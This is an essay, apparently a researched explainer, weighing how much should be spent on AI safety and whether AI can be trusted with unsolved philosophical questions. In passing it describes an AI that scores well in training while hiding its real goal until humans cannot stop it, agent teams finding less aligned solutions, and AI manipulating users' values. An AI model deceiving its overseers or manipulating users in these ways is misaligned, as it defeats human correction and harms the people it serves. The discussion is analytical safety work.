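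A simpler approach is to ask how much a given budget would have to reduce the risk. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so an extra billion dollars for safety pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 3.3 million. Ten billion dollars a year for a decade would have to lower it by 0.003 percentage points, or about one three-hundredth of a 1% risk. Spending $310 billion a year, or 1% of American GDP, over the same period would have to lower it by 0.09 percentage points, almost a tenth of that risk. Raising spending from the one or two billion dollars a year that the world may spend today to ten billion therefore requires rather little faith in safety research, though raising it to 1% of American GDP requires a lot. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", a weaker claim that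 is much easier to defend than any of his percentages.

Popular summaries have made the gap look larger and more exact than it is. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gave Jones's range as 1 to 8% of GDP, "or roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion", but if 1% is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion. The post compared its dollar range with worldwide safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much, or more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). If the world now spends one or two billion dollars, counting companies' computing power, $310 billion is only about 150 to 300 times as much.

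A reader of the post raised a more basic objection. Global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the American government's figure. If that is the best other use of the money, a billion dollars spent on AI safety has to save 200,000 lives on average to compete. Counting everyone in the world, this means lowering the probability of extinction by about 1 in 40,000, which is far harder than 1 in 3.3 million but still not an absurd hope. The post's author replied, fairly, that Jones was trying to persuade policy-makers in terms they already use. A government that spends $10 million to prevent a death on the road can't consistently refuse to pay as much to prevent one from AI, though the same argument may not apply to a philanthropist.

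### What a larger budget could buy

At $500,000 a year per person, $310 billion would employ 620,000 safety researchers, more than 500 times the number McAleese counted. No field could absorb that many people quickly, because most of them would have no training in the subject and would need someone to supervise them and find them worthwhile projects.

Spending in Jones's sense covers more than salaries, though. During the pandemic, Americans mostly gave up activities, such as flying and eating in restaurants. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, likewise count bans on risky production methods as a sacrifice of consumption for safety. Anthropic's delay in training a powerful new model would count too. Society could therefore "spend" a good deal on restraint without hiring anyone, so the shortage of researchers is a much weaker objection to that kind of spending.

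Computing power is also easier to buy than experienced people, so the budget could grow faster if AI systems could do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether they can in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned AI agents to correct ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve a model's scores on several public safety tests without making it much less capable.

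The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test held back from the agents, in simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Starting from human ideas didn't improve the agents' results, so they may need little guidance from experienced researchers on this sort of task.

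This is good evidence that compute can replace scarce people once somebody has turned the problem into a score, but much weaker evidence about extinction. Shulman and Thornley describe a powerful AI that has reason to perform well in training and conceal its real goal until humans can no longer stop it. Such an AI could get an excellent score on a test of deception. In terms of Jones's curve, automated research could make spending more effective against the failures that people know how to measure without reducing the rest of the risk. If most of the danger lies in the rest, φ stays low however much compute the agents receive. The researchers seem aware of this limit, since their title includes the phrase "well-characterized". Anthropic also developed the agents, and its alignment research blog describes another experiment in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned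 solutions than single agents did. Someone would have to check for that problem before handing safety research to thousands of agents.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024), published in *Science*, made a well-known proposal that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, which doesn't require estimating how effective the spending would be. A third of the compute Anthropic used for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion, compared with the roughly $360 million implied by its own 6% figure. Yet even a third of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026, part of which has to serve its customers, would be about $17 billion, or one-twentieth of Jones's 1%.

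The proposal is easy to state, and the safety budget would grow automatically as companies put more into building powerful systems. But a third is a rule of thumb. It would give safety too little if the research turned out to be both effective and expensive, and too much if there were few good projects left to fund. It would also require the same share from a company that did no research on dangerous systems as from one that did only that.

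### Where the estimate of the risk comes from

Jones calls his 1% figure conservative, and it is lower than many researchers' estimates. He cites *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% risk over a century by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe. If the risk is constant, that is about 1% a decade.

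These estimates are not strong evidence for a particular number. There has never been a global catastrophe of this kind, so nobody can check them against past cases, and knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting how those systems will affect civilization. Shulman and Thornley also note that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different versions of the same question. Forecasters have done poorly even on much easier questions about AI. In August 2021 a group of them predicted scores on four AI benchmarks for the following June, and on two the actual score fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely.

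The surveys don't quite measure what Jones's model requires, either. Shulman and Thornley describe one whose median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. People may survive losing control of their future, and a method based on the value of a statistical life doesn't put a price on that loss. The risk could also be 5% overall but almost zero in the next ten years. These mismatches could make Jones's 1% too high or too low.

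The estimates do show that many informed people cannot rule the danger out, which is nearly enough to justify a modest budget. The case for a larger budget depends more on whether the experts are right. If the true risk is 0.1%, spending $10 billion a year for a decade would still pay for itself by removing about 3% of that risk. Spending 1% of GDP would have to remove more than 90% of it, which is too much to count on.

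### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some advocates of safety spending appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. This view, longtermism, makes almost any reduction in extinction risk look worth the money. Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't rely on it, because many voters don't believe that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on longtermism would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do now.

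Their calculation covers a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so among 330 million people the package would save at least 181,500 lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life, $7 million, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, as though all of it came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

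The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support this figure by imagining a huge number of worlds like this one and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They consider this a cautious estimate and think 0.5 points more likely, but the thought experiment only restates the probability. Still, their other choices make their conclusion harder to reach. If they used 0.5 points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

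AI accounts for little of the package, and most of the rest is for biological defenses. In a footnote, they say that AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion" over the decade, or at most about $1 billion a year. That is less than a three-hundredth of Jones's 1% and no more than the world may already be spending, though the world figure includes money from companies and other countries. They also don't say how much of the 0.1 points comes from AI. The argument strongly supports the method, and preparing for catastrophes in general, but it is little help in deciding how much AI safety should get.

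The gap between $1 billion and $310 billion comes mostly from the calculations' different starting points. Shulman and Thornley list measures they can describe and add up the costs, while Jones puts a monetary value on the danger and assumes that more spending would keep reducing it smoothly. A careful government would want an approach in between, with a much longer list of AI projects than Shulman and Thornley's and evidence on what each would achieve. Their cost estimate is probably too low now that safety research uses so much compute, but it at least covers work that somebody could start on.

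### Growth as a reason to accept risk

Powerful AI could also make people much richer, and a society that slows AI down for safety gives up some of that wealth. Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk the gains would be worth. In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up" and serve only to show how the trade-off works.

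In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI, if at all, depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is 1%. If consumption loses value slowly (Jones uses a logarithm for this case), society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for living standards 55 times higher. If it loses value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start in either case.

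Longer lives change this result because they don't lose value the way a bigger house or a second car does. Jones next considers a single gamble on AI, in which all the risk comes at once. With the faster loss of value, a society should accept at most a 4.9% risk of extinction for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for unlimited consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise to 29%, because people would then be weighing lives against lives. Jones adds that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and so might want a lower limit. His model treats the two as equal.

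A society willing to accept a 29% risk would still much prefer the same benefits at 5%, so a high limit is no argument against safety spending. Jones acknowledges that he left out both safety work and the option of waiting for it. An essay for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds them to his model, along with growth of 2% a year without AI. Including that growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. A six-month pause that lowered the annual risk by 5 or 10% reduced welfare in most of the cases considered, because it delayed the gains. Longer pauses helped when they made AI safer quickly enough, and the essay's author later found a coding error that had hidden some cases where a pause is worthwhile. In this model, too, the result depends heavily on how much the time or money improves safety.

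Growth might also make people more careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety a luxury, meaning that people want more of it as they get richer. Another thousand dollars of consumption matters less to a rich person, who also has a more comfortable life to lose. In their model, technology makes the world more dangerous each year, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up to reduce the danger. The risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve economists use for other problems that get worse and then better as countries develop. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving indefinitely. Faster growth can then be safer in the long run, because it shortens the dangerous period. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell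 and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concluded that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that care will come with wealth, but it offers little help with the next decade. In their illustrative simulation, annual risk is 0.1% today, and the planner makes no sacrifice for safety until about 25 years from now. They call this a potentially unappealing feature of a simple model and say that a small change would produce earlier spending. They also distinguish the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. Much of the worry about AI concerns the second kind, for which faster progress could raise or lower total risk.

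The curve also depends on someone choosing sensibly for everyone. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), point out that a lack of coordination could keep a rich society from buying the safety it wants. They add that if AI systems' values become fixed before people recognize the danger, the spending may come too late to help. An online commenter on the first version of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly argued that states pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest by a rival, and may keep doing so however rich they become.

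## Why unsolved philosophical problems might matter, and who works on them

Jones's method puts a monetary value on deaths, so it is much less useful for assessing a future in which everyone survives but civilization then permanently commits itself to a mistake about what is worth wanting. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe covers that outcome if it is bad enough. Dai considers it a serious possibility, because powerful AI would push people into acting on philosophical questions that nobody knows how to answer. If he is right, a society could spend heavily on AI safety and still neglect part of the problem.

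### Working without a method

Dai defines philosophy as work on confusing questions that have no established method. To count as a method, an approach need only work tolerably well and be something people can state explicitly. This excludes long division, since a teacher can write down the steps, but includes the question of whether a person should care about what happens to an exact copy of themselves, since nobody can write down steps for answering it.

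*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* connects this idea to a well-known weakness of machine learning. A system trained on one sort of data often does badly on another, and it may give wrong answers with full confidence. People sometimes notice that a case is unlike anything they have dealt with before, feel confused, and start to reason instead of applying old habits. One of Dai's examples is deciding whether learning algorithms deserve moral concern. Philosophy in this sense is how people cope with situations that nothing has prepared them for, and transformative AI would produce many of them.

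One commenter thought ordinary statistics could account for the confusion. Someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times expects heads again. A single tail makes them less sure what kind of coin it is, and their confusion prompts them to explore before betting again. This may well explain how people notice that something is wrong, but it explains less about how they come up with an idea outside the possibilities they started with, which is the part of philosophy Dai would most like to understand.

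Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end an argument and is usually much easier to check than to find. In philosophy every argument invites a counterargument, and he suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. He finds the endless debates less embarrassing than many people do, because a method that can be applied to almost any problem would probably be slow.

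Dai has described several versions of metaphilosophy's task, which is to understand how this slow method works. A modest one is to look for something philosophical problems have in common besides the lack of a method, or to find explicit methods for some of them. The most ambitious is to explain the whole general ability, which he admits may be impossible. His model of success is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for ideal prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and combines their predictions, giving more weight to shorter programs. No real computer could carry it out in full, but it gives researchers a precise idea of what learning from data approximates, and nobody has anything comparable for philosophy.

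Dai also wants a theory of how people ought to reason about philosophical questions, convincing enough that they would trust an AI built on it. A description of how philosophers argue would not be enough, because a sociologist could explain how they win arguments without identifying which arguments were good.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He then lists the ways he knows of that AI could still turn out well, three at first and two more that other people later suggested.

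Humanity could try to answer all the important questions in advance and build the answers into AI, but it is unlikely to finish before AI arrives. It would need a complete list of the questions, and people have worked on some of them for thousands of years without reaching a final solution.

Alternatively, people could solve metaphilosophy instead of hundreds of separate problems and build the solution into AI, which would then work out the other answers itself. Dai also thinks an AI that really understood good reasoning could tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. But metaphilosophy remains unsolved, and Dai reported in 2023 that he was not making much progress on it alone.

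An AI might instead learn philosophy from human examples, or consult detailed simulations of people. Dai bases his doubts about learning from examples on a simple model in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, in which philosophers propose and judge ideas, and everything they have read and thought so far changes how they do both. A machine might learn to judge ideas tolerably well, but examples of truly new ideas are rare, and the changes in how a philosopher thinks leave no record to learn from. A machine that could only judge would have to search for the arguments it rated highest, and some of those would probably score well only because they exploited flaws in its judgment. A commenter proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning and acting on conclusions that most of them found acceptable. Dai answered that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had noticed,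 so nobody would know to test for it.

Everyone could also agree to halt technological progress before making irreversible choices, and then spend as long as it takes on philosophy. Writers call this a long reflection. Dai mentions thousands or millions of years, though he adds that a century would be much the same strategically. Any such halt requires all the capable actors to hold back for generations. In his July 2026 essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai adds that the people doing the reflecting overrate their own competence and are easily swayed by flattery, status and plausible ideologies. They might go astray or declare the work finished too early.

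The remaining possibility is corrigible AI, which accepts correction and defers to its overseers. Users who care about philosophy could then work through it slowly with the AI's help. Dai's main worry here is value corruption, in which the AI changes its users' values, through manipulation or by accident, until they want things they would have rejected on careful reflection.

None of these objections proves that an approach must fail, and humanity needs only one approach to succeed. If each of the five had a one-in-five chance and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one worked would be about two in three. They are probably not independent, because most of the approaches depend on somebody recognizing a good philosophical answer, whether to program it into a machine, to grade the machine's attempts or to know when a long reflection is over. If people are bad at that,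 several of the approaches fail together. Dai's argument is therefore strongest as an argument about human judgment, and the number of items on his list matters less than it seems.

Some of these questions already bear on how to design AI. Dai gives the example of metaethics, the study of what values are. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, an AI that faithfully serves human values could help people do something terrible. If there are no such truths, an AI built to discover and obey them could do anything. And if people can be mistaken about their own values, they need help thinking about them, and an AI designed to take their present wishes as final won't provide it. Dai suspects that many researchers unknowingly choose between these theories by picking a design.

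### Signing a charter too early

Suppose a society has AI that can settle other planets and enforce a single charter on all of them, and nobody can amend the charter later. Most citizens believe that pleasure is the only thing of value, so the draft charter instructs the AI to fill every settled planet with digital minds that feel as much pleasure as possible.

The draft relies on at least three philosophical claims: that only pleasure matters, that creating more happy beings makes the world better, and that digital minds can feel. If the last claim is wrong, the machines will fill the planets with computers that experience nothing, and the society will have wasted its future by its own standards. It doesn't know how to run any experiment that would reveal the mistake. The charter could pass every engineering test and work exactly as designed, because the mistake is in what the engineers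 were told to build.

Whether the society should sign the charter now or wait depends on how much study would improve the charter and how risky it is to wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the charter has a 60% chance of being right, and that a century of study would produce one with a 90% chance. The risk that a war or a rival ruins everything in the meantime is r. If a right charter is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, signing now is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − r), so waiting is better if r is below one-third. If a century of study would raise the chance only to 65%, waiting is better only if r is below about 8%.

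William_S, a commenter on Dai's post, objected that a pretty good future is different from an optimal one. Getting philosophy right enough for people's descendants to live happy lives might not be very hard, even if an ideal future would require answers that nobody can find. This distinction greatly changes the calculation in the example. If a wrong charter still leads to a future 80% as good as the best one, signing now is worth 0.92, and a century of study would raise that only to 0.98. The society should then wait only if the risk of waiting is below about 6%, even though its chance of being wrong is the same as before.

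Dai conceded a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but didn't think anyone trying to minimize existential risk should count on it. William_S accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because large amounts of value could be at stake, but not as a reason to think that a pretty good future requires great philosophical progress. That seems right as the argument stands. How much more effort it justifies depends on how bad a typical philosophical mistake would be. People in later centuries could still correct a charter that made their utopias slightly dull, but nobody would be there to correct one that filled the planets with computers that lack consciousness.

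Another commenter, Shmi, objected that when people claim there are only so many ways to do something, it is usually because they lack imagination. Dai replied that he had never called the list complete and had asked readers for more. He also thought it significant that people had worked on the problem for some time and every plausible approach they had found looked hard. Shmi agreed that this was some evidence and offered an example from physics that supports Dai's point. After physicists had described electromagnetism in quantum terms, nobody expected gravity to remain without a quantum description for another half-century.

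He also gave an example for the other side. He recalled that Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach to quantum theory for years because its equations broke down at extremely high energies. Others found a way to calculate around the flaw, and the result became the most precise theory in physics, although in his view its mathematics is still inconsistent. AI developers might likewise find ways to be safe enough while the philosophical problems remain unsolved. The physicists, however, could check every calculation against a measurement, so they knew their workaround worked. Someone who worked around an unsolved question about consciousness or moral truth would have no similar check, at least for now.

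### Who works on these problems

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai complained that almost nobody shared his interest in metaphilosophy. He wrote that he had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and that none had mentioned the subject. He also described the positions of four people he knew, without naming them. One expected the first very capable AI to gain a large lead and produce digital copies of human minds, to which it could leave the philosophical questions. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent, felt fairly sure it would work, and was too busy to discuss it. A third kept metaphilosophy in mind while mostly doing other things. The fourth agreed that it was important and neglected, but thought they were better suited to working on getting AI to do what its users intend.

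Four acquaintances are too small a sample to generalize from, and nobody can check what they told him in private, but their reasons are still informative. Only the first two had any reason to think the problem would resolve itself, and they had different solutions in mind. The last seems to have made a sensible choice, given their talents. If enough people make sensible choices for that reason, an important problem can be left with nobody working on it full-time.

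Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful than Dai that people would manage with corrigible AI, but he also wrote in 2019 that the problem seemed real, that almost no one was working on it, and that it could use more thought.

In October 2025 Dai told Toby Ord that Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, was the only professional philosopher he knew of in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Dai had published a list of relevant philosophical problems six years earlier. A few philosophers had told him they found it helpful, but he knew of no work that had come of it. Ord replied that 99% of academic philosophers had never heard of these possibilities and would be unlikely to change fields if they had. He guessed that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. Some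 of them, such as William MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith, had worked on several of the problems on Dai's list. Dai answered that none of them worked on alignment close to full-time.

A philosopher who had moved into AI safety corrected Dai, saying that at least a few philosophers at Anthropic were working on alignment. Dai follows the subject closely and had missed them, so other companies may also employ philosophers he hasn't heard of. There still seems to be no public count for any large AI company. Even a count wouldn't show how many of them work on metaphilosophy, since a philosopher who writes guidelines for a chatbot's behavior is doing useful work on ethics but may never have time to ask what makes ethical reasoning reliable.

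Ord's account of his own work helps explain the shortage. He was dividing his research time about evenly between philosophy and essays on how AI improves as developers add computing power. He suspected that the philosophy was generally more important, but the essays got more response and their progress was easier to judge. He also saw little demand for philosophical work among AI researchers, who probably wouldn't use it unless its author worked hard to meet the right people and persuade them to take it seriously.

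Universities have studied metaphilosophy for much longer than this circle has existed, and the journal *Metaphilosophy* has appeared since 1970. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, has an overview of part of the literature that recommends a 2007 book by Timothy Williamson as an introduction. Williamson considers philosophy continuous with other inquiry. In his view it is a science, though not a natural one, and it differs from physics no more than mathematics does. If philosophy needs no special method, whatever makes AI good at mathematics and science may make it good at philosophy too, and Dai has less reason to worry. Dai has answered by asking for a philosophical equivalent of Solomonoff induction. That is a fair challenge, though Williamson could reply that most sciences made good progress for centuries without such a formula.

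"Virtually nobody" is therefore wrong if it refers to everyone who studies how philosophy works, but much closer to the truth if it refers to people who study it in order to make an AI, or a civilization, better at philosophy before a deadline. A few groups do work on this. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has recorded a discussion of whether people could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than they are. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger whom Forethought hosted as a visiting scholar, argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that the main obstacle is that people generally can't verify the answers. The essay contest drew 90 entries, and AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* starts, like Dai, from the view that philosophy is the study of confusing questions. Readers of Dai's posts disagree about whether Forethought's work is metaphilosophy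 in his sense or only close to it.

If the 50 philosophers in Ord's guess spend between a tenth and a half of their working time on the kind of problem Dai has in mind, they amount to 5 to 25 full-time equivalents. Adding a few people for the essayists, independent writers and company staff Ord may have missed gives a range of about 5 to 30. The true figure could easily lie outside this range, because the shares of working time are also guesses. Counting only people who work full-time on metaphilosophy itself for the sake of AI might give a total close to zero, while including every academic who publishes on philosophical method would raise it many times over.

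At the salaries assumed earlier for safety researchers, 5 to 30 people would cost $1 million to $15 million a year. That headcount equals about 0.5% to 3% of the 1,100 people McAleese counted in AI safety. Even 30 people is a small group for problems that include consciousness, the nature of value and the theory of rational choice. On the test of coverage, someone is working on these problems, but that probably depends on a few people staying interested.

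### Objections to investing more

The fullest case against putting more into the field came in a reply to Dai's 2023 post, from a commenter who was probably Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture. His reasons for staying out of the field are more interesting because he cared about the subject and was glad that someone worked on it.

His complaint that metaphilosophy is too broad a concept matters in practice because a funder can't easily pay for research on everything, or tell when a grant has succeeded. Other readers suggested starting with a particular set of questions and looking for what unites them afterwards, or working on the theory of agents, which studies how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make choices. Dai did not directly answer the point about breadth in that exchange. His later division of metaphilosophy into smaller and larger tasks partly answers it,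 because a researcher can look for an explicit method for one kind of philosophical problem without first explaining all of philosophy. The objection is a good reason to fund narrow projects rather than none.

The commenter, possibly Leahy, also argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular feedback from reality. He expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from sitting and thinking, and held that good philosophy should make a person more capable. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asked which philosophical questions building a company would clarify, and asked for past examples of this working. The commenter replied that nearly everything humans know came from close contact with reality, so anyone who hopes to make progress without it should explain how.

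Neither of them quite won this argument. Starting a company could teach someone a lot about why institutions fail and how badly people judge their own competence, which is on Dai's list of human flaws, but it is hard to see how it would teach anyone whether digital minds are conscious. The lack of feedback is also a large part of what worries Dai. If AI systems adopted a false theory of physics, their machines would stop working, but they could adopt a false theory of what is valuable without anyone noticing, because their machines would still work. The objection is therefore a reason to expect less from each philosopher, but it doesn't make the underlying problem less dangerous.

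A related fear is that more philosophy would make things worse. Intellectuals have often been the most eager to commit a society to a detailed system of values. Dai shares some of this fear, and lists Objectivism, the philosophy of Ayn Rand, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union, among the plausible-sounding arguments that have led people astray. He chose metaphilosophy partly because it seemed the least likely to do harm of all the AI-related subjects he could work on. This is believable while the field mostly gives people reasons to doubt their own conclusions, but it would be less believable if the field claimed to have found the correct method and offered it to an AI company.

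A harder objection to meet is that a theory of good reasoning will arrive too late to use if, as the same commenter feared, humanity is about to die out for lack of regulation and AI safety. Dai replied that extinction is not the worst possible outcome. Speaking selfishly, he was somewhat more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that is aligned in some narrow technical sense. The commenter thought such futures extremely unlikely, and believed that ordinary decent values would avoid most of them without any attempt to maximize the good.

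They both wanted humanity to have more time, and the commenter thought that extra years would help philosophy as well as engineering. They disagreed mostly about where one more able person should work. The urgency argument is strong for someone who could do either kind of work equally well. But a good philosopher may be a mediocre engineer or lobbyist, and adding ten people to metaphilosophy would reduce the rest of the safety field's staff by less than 1%, even if all ten came from there. So few people work on metaphilosophy that a funder could think it should have a dozen researchers without believing it is the most important problem.

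Money may not buy much progress, however. The philosopher who had moved into AI safety considered working on Dai's problems but decided against it because he found them important but intractable. He said that getting a good grasp of any one of them requires reading and thinking hard about at least ten papers, then probably writing a book that few people will read. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to get other philosophers to agree about ethics, and very few did. In population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people in them, proofs show that every possible theory has some unwelcome implication.

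Dai's own record fits this pessimism. His 2010 essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* suggested that so few people had thought seriously about the subject that easy discoveries might be close. Thirteen years later he had not found many. One man's spare-time work is a weak test of a field, but it is the best-documented test, and anyone who expects quick results from a small grant should take it into account. Dai argues that if the problems are too hard to solve in time, that is a reason to slow AI down. This follows only if slower AI would give philosophy time to advance, and if somebody is able to slow it. In the meantime, he no longer asks philosophers to solve the problems directly, and would rather they helped AI researchers and the public see that the problems exist.

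There may also be no right method. Persson argues in *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy* that the purpose of philosophy is to reach a rational consensus on its main questions, and that it apparently can't, because philosophical arguments are bound to be inconclusive. He does credit philosophy with drawing ever finer distinctions, which is a kind of progress. Ord, who is sympathetic to Dai, told him in 2026 that he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. To call someone bad at a task, we need some idea of what doing it well would look like.

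Dai's favorite illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box and leave an open box containing a thousand dollars. Many professional philosophers would take both, since the contents are already fixed and two boxes contain more than one. Dai counts this as evidence that humans do a lot of bad philosophy, but those philosophers think he is mistaken. A theory of good reasoning has to be tested on cases where people already agree on the answer, so Newcomb's problem can't serve as a test.

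Dai grants that there may be no correct method, but a reader of his 2023 post pointed out that this could make the work more pressing. A sufficiently capable AI might find the correct method without help if there is one. If there isn't, the methods people want their successors to use are partly a matter of choice, and even a very intelligent AI couldn't work out what they would have chosen. People would have to decide for themselves, preferably before handing the questions to a much smarter AI.

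## Whether the philosophy can be left to AI or to a later time

The main reply to Dai is that society can safely neglect these problems for now. AI may soon do philosophy better than people can, or at least help them do it, and many of the questions may not need answers until long after powerful AI exists. If either is true, it is not alarming that the field has only 5 to 30 people.

### Why AI might be good enough

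Developers train language models on an enormous body of writing that includes a lot of philosophy, then adjust them to give answers that human graders prefer. A reader of Dai's 2023 post asked why this wouldn't make AI philosophically competent without any special effort. The reader also thought that people would notice if it didn't, and that they would be reluctant to hand power to an AI they knew to be a poor philosopher, just as they wouldn't employ one as a mathematician if it was bad at math.

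This argument is good when AI is obviously incompetent. Dai himself says that almost nobody trusts today's AI to do philosophy. He is more worried about a later stage, when AI seems to have improved much more than it has and it becomes hard to talk people out of relying on it. The reader had partly anticipated this and answered that philosophy isn't special. An AI could also propose economic policies that look good and turn out badly, so researchers should work on the general problem of training AI to be right instead of just looking right. Dai replied that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. That difference matters for irreversible decisions, though a general solution, if anyone found one, would cover philosophy as well.

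AI could also be useful without having philosophical views of its own. The philosopher who moved into AI safety expects corrigible assistants to map out whole debates, listing every view on a question, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend careers filling in a small part of such a map, and they make enough mistakes that their successors can't rely on their work.

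Dai doubts that people could use the finished map. If every argument gets three replies, ten rounds of debate produce almost 90,000 of them, and spending ten minutes on each would take a person about seven working years. An assistant could leave out the unpromising branches, but choosing them takes philosophical judgment. People who have read the same literature also reach different conclusions, and anyone short of time will be tempted to ask the AI for the answer.

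### Plans for an AI philosopher

Bentham's Bulldog is more ambitious, and gives about 60% odds that the world could build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that philosophy needs few experiments, so AI could advance quickly in it even when physical research is slow. Another is that people came to know some philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction rather than philosophical insight, so developers who deliberately aim for clear thinking should be able to do better. An advanced civilization would also have a great deal of machine labor to invent better training methods.

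The 60% refers to what is possible in principle, and the essay gives no date. Someone could accept the figure and still expect the first competent AI philosopher to arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform.

The essay's most modest scenario, "GPT10 and Claude 8", extends today's models, which the essay ranks above most undergraduates but below PhD students. Their successors might be better than any human philosopher at clarifying claims and finding objections. The essay predicts that they would make sensible decisions, but that humanity would still lose most of the future's possible value because AI systems would disagree about the hardest questions, as philosophers do now. In a more hopeful scenario, whatever makes an AI superintelligent also makes it good at philosophy. But the essay acknowledges that careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, without correcting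 the mistaken ones it started with.

In the "escalating ladder" plan, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions. Developers use the grades to train a better generation, which then grades its successors. This requires graders to recognize philosophy better than their own, as people often can. Many readers can see that Parfit is doing very good philosophy, even though they couldn't write like him. But graders may be unable to do this above some level. A perfect follower of Kant might also reason as well as a perfect utilitarian while disagreeing about what to do. The choice of the first graders matters too, because philosophers from different traditions sometimes refuse to count each other's work as philosophy.

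The plan that the essay calls arguably the most promising comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might rely heavily on intuition, for example, and others on simple theories. The developers would test them all in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy.

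However, two of these systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether only pleasure matters, and no forecasting score could show which is right. The plan works only if methods that work well in subjects with checkable answers also work well in other subjects, which is itself a philosophical claim. The essay concedes that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. It suggests trusting very different systems where they agree. That would be sensible if they had reached their conclusions independently, but systems trained on the same human writing could share its mistakes.

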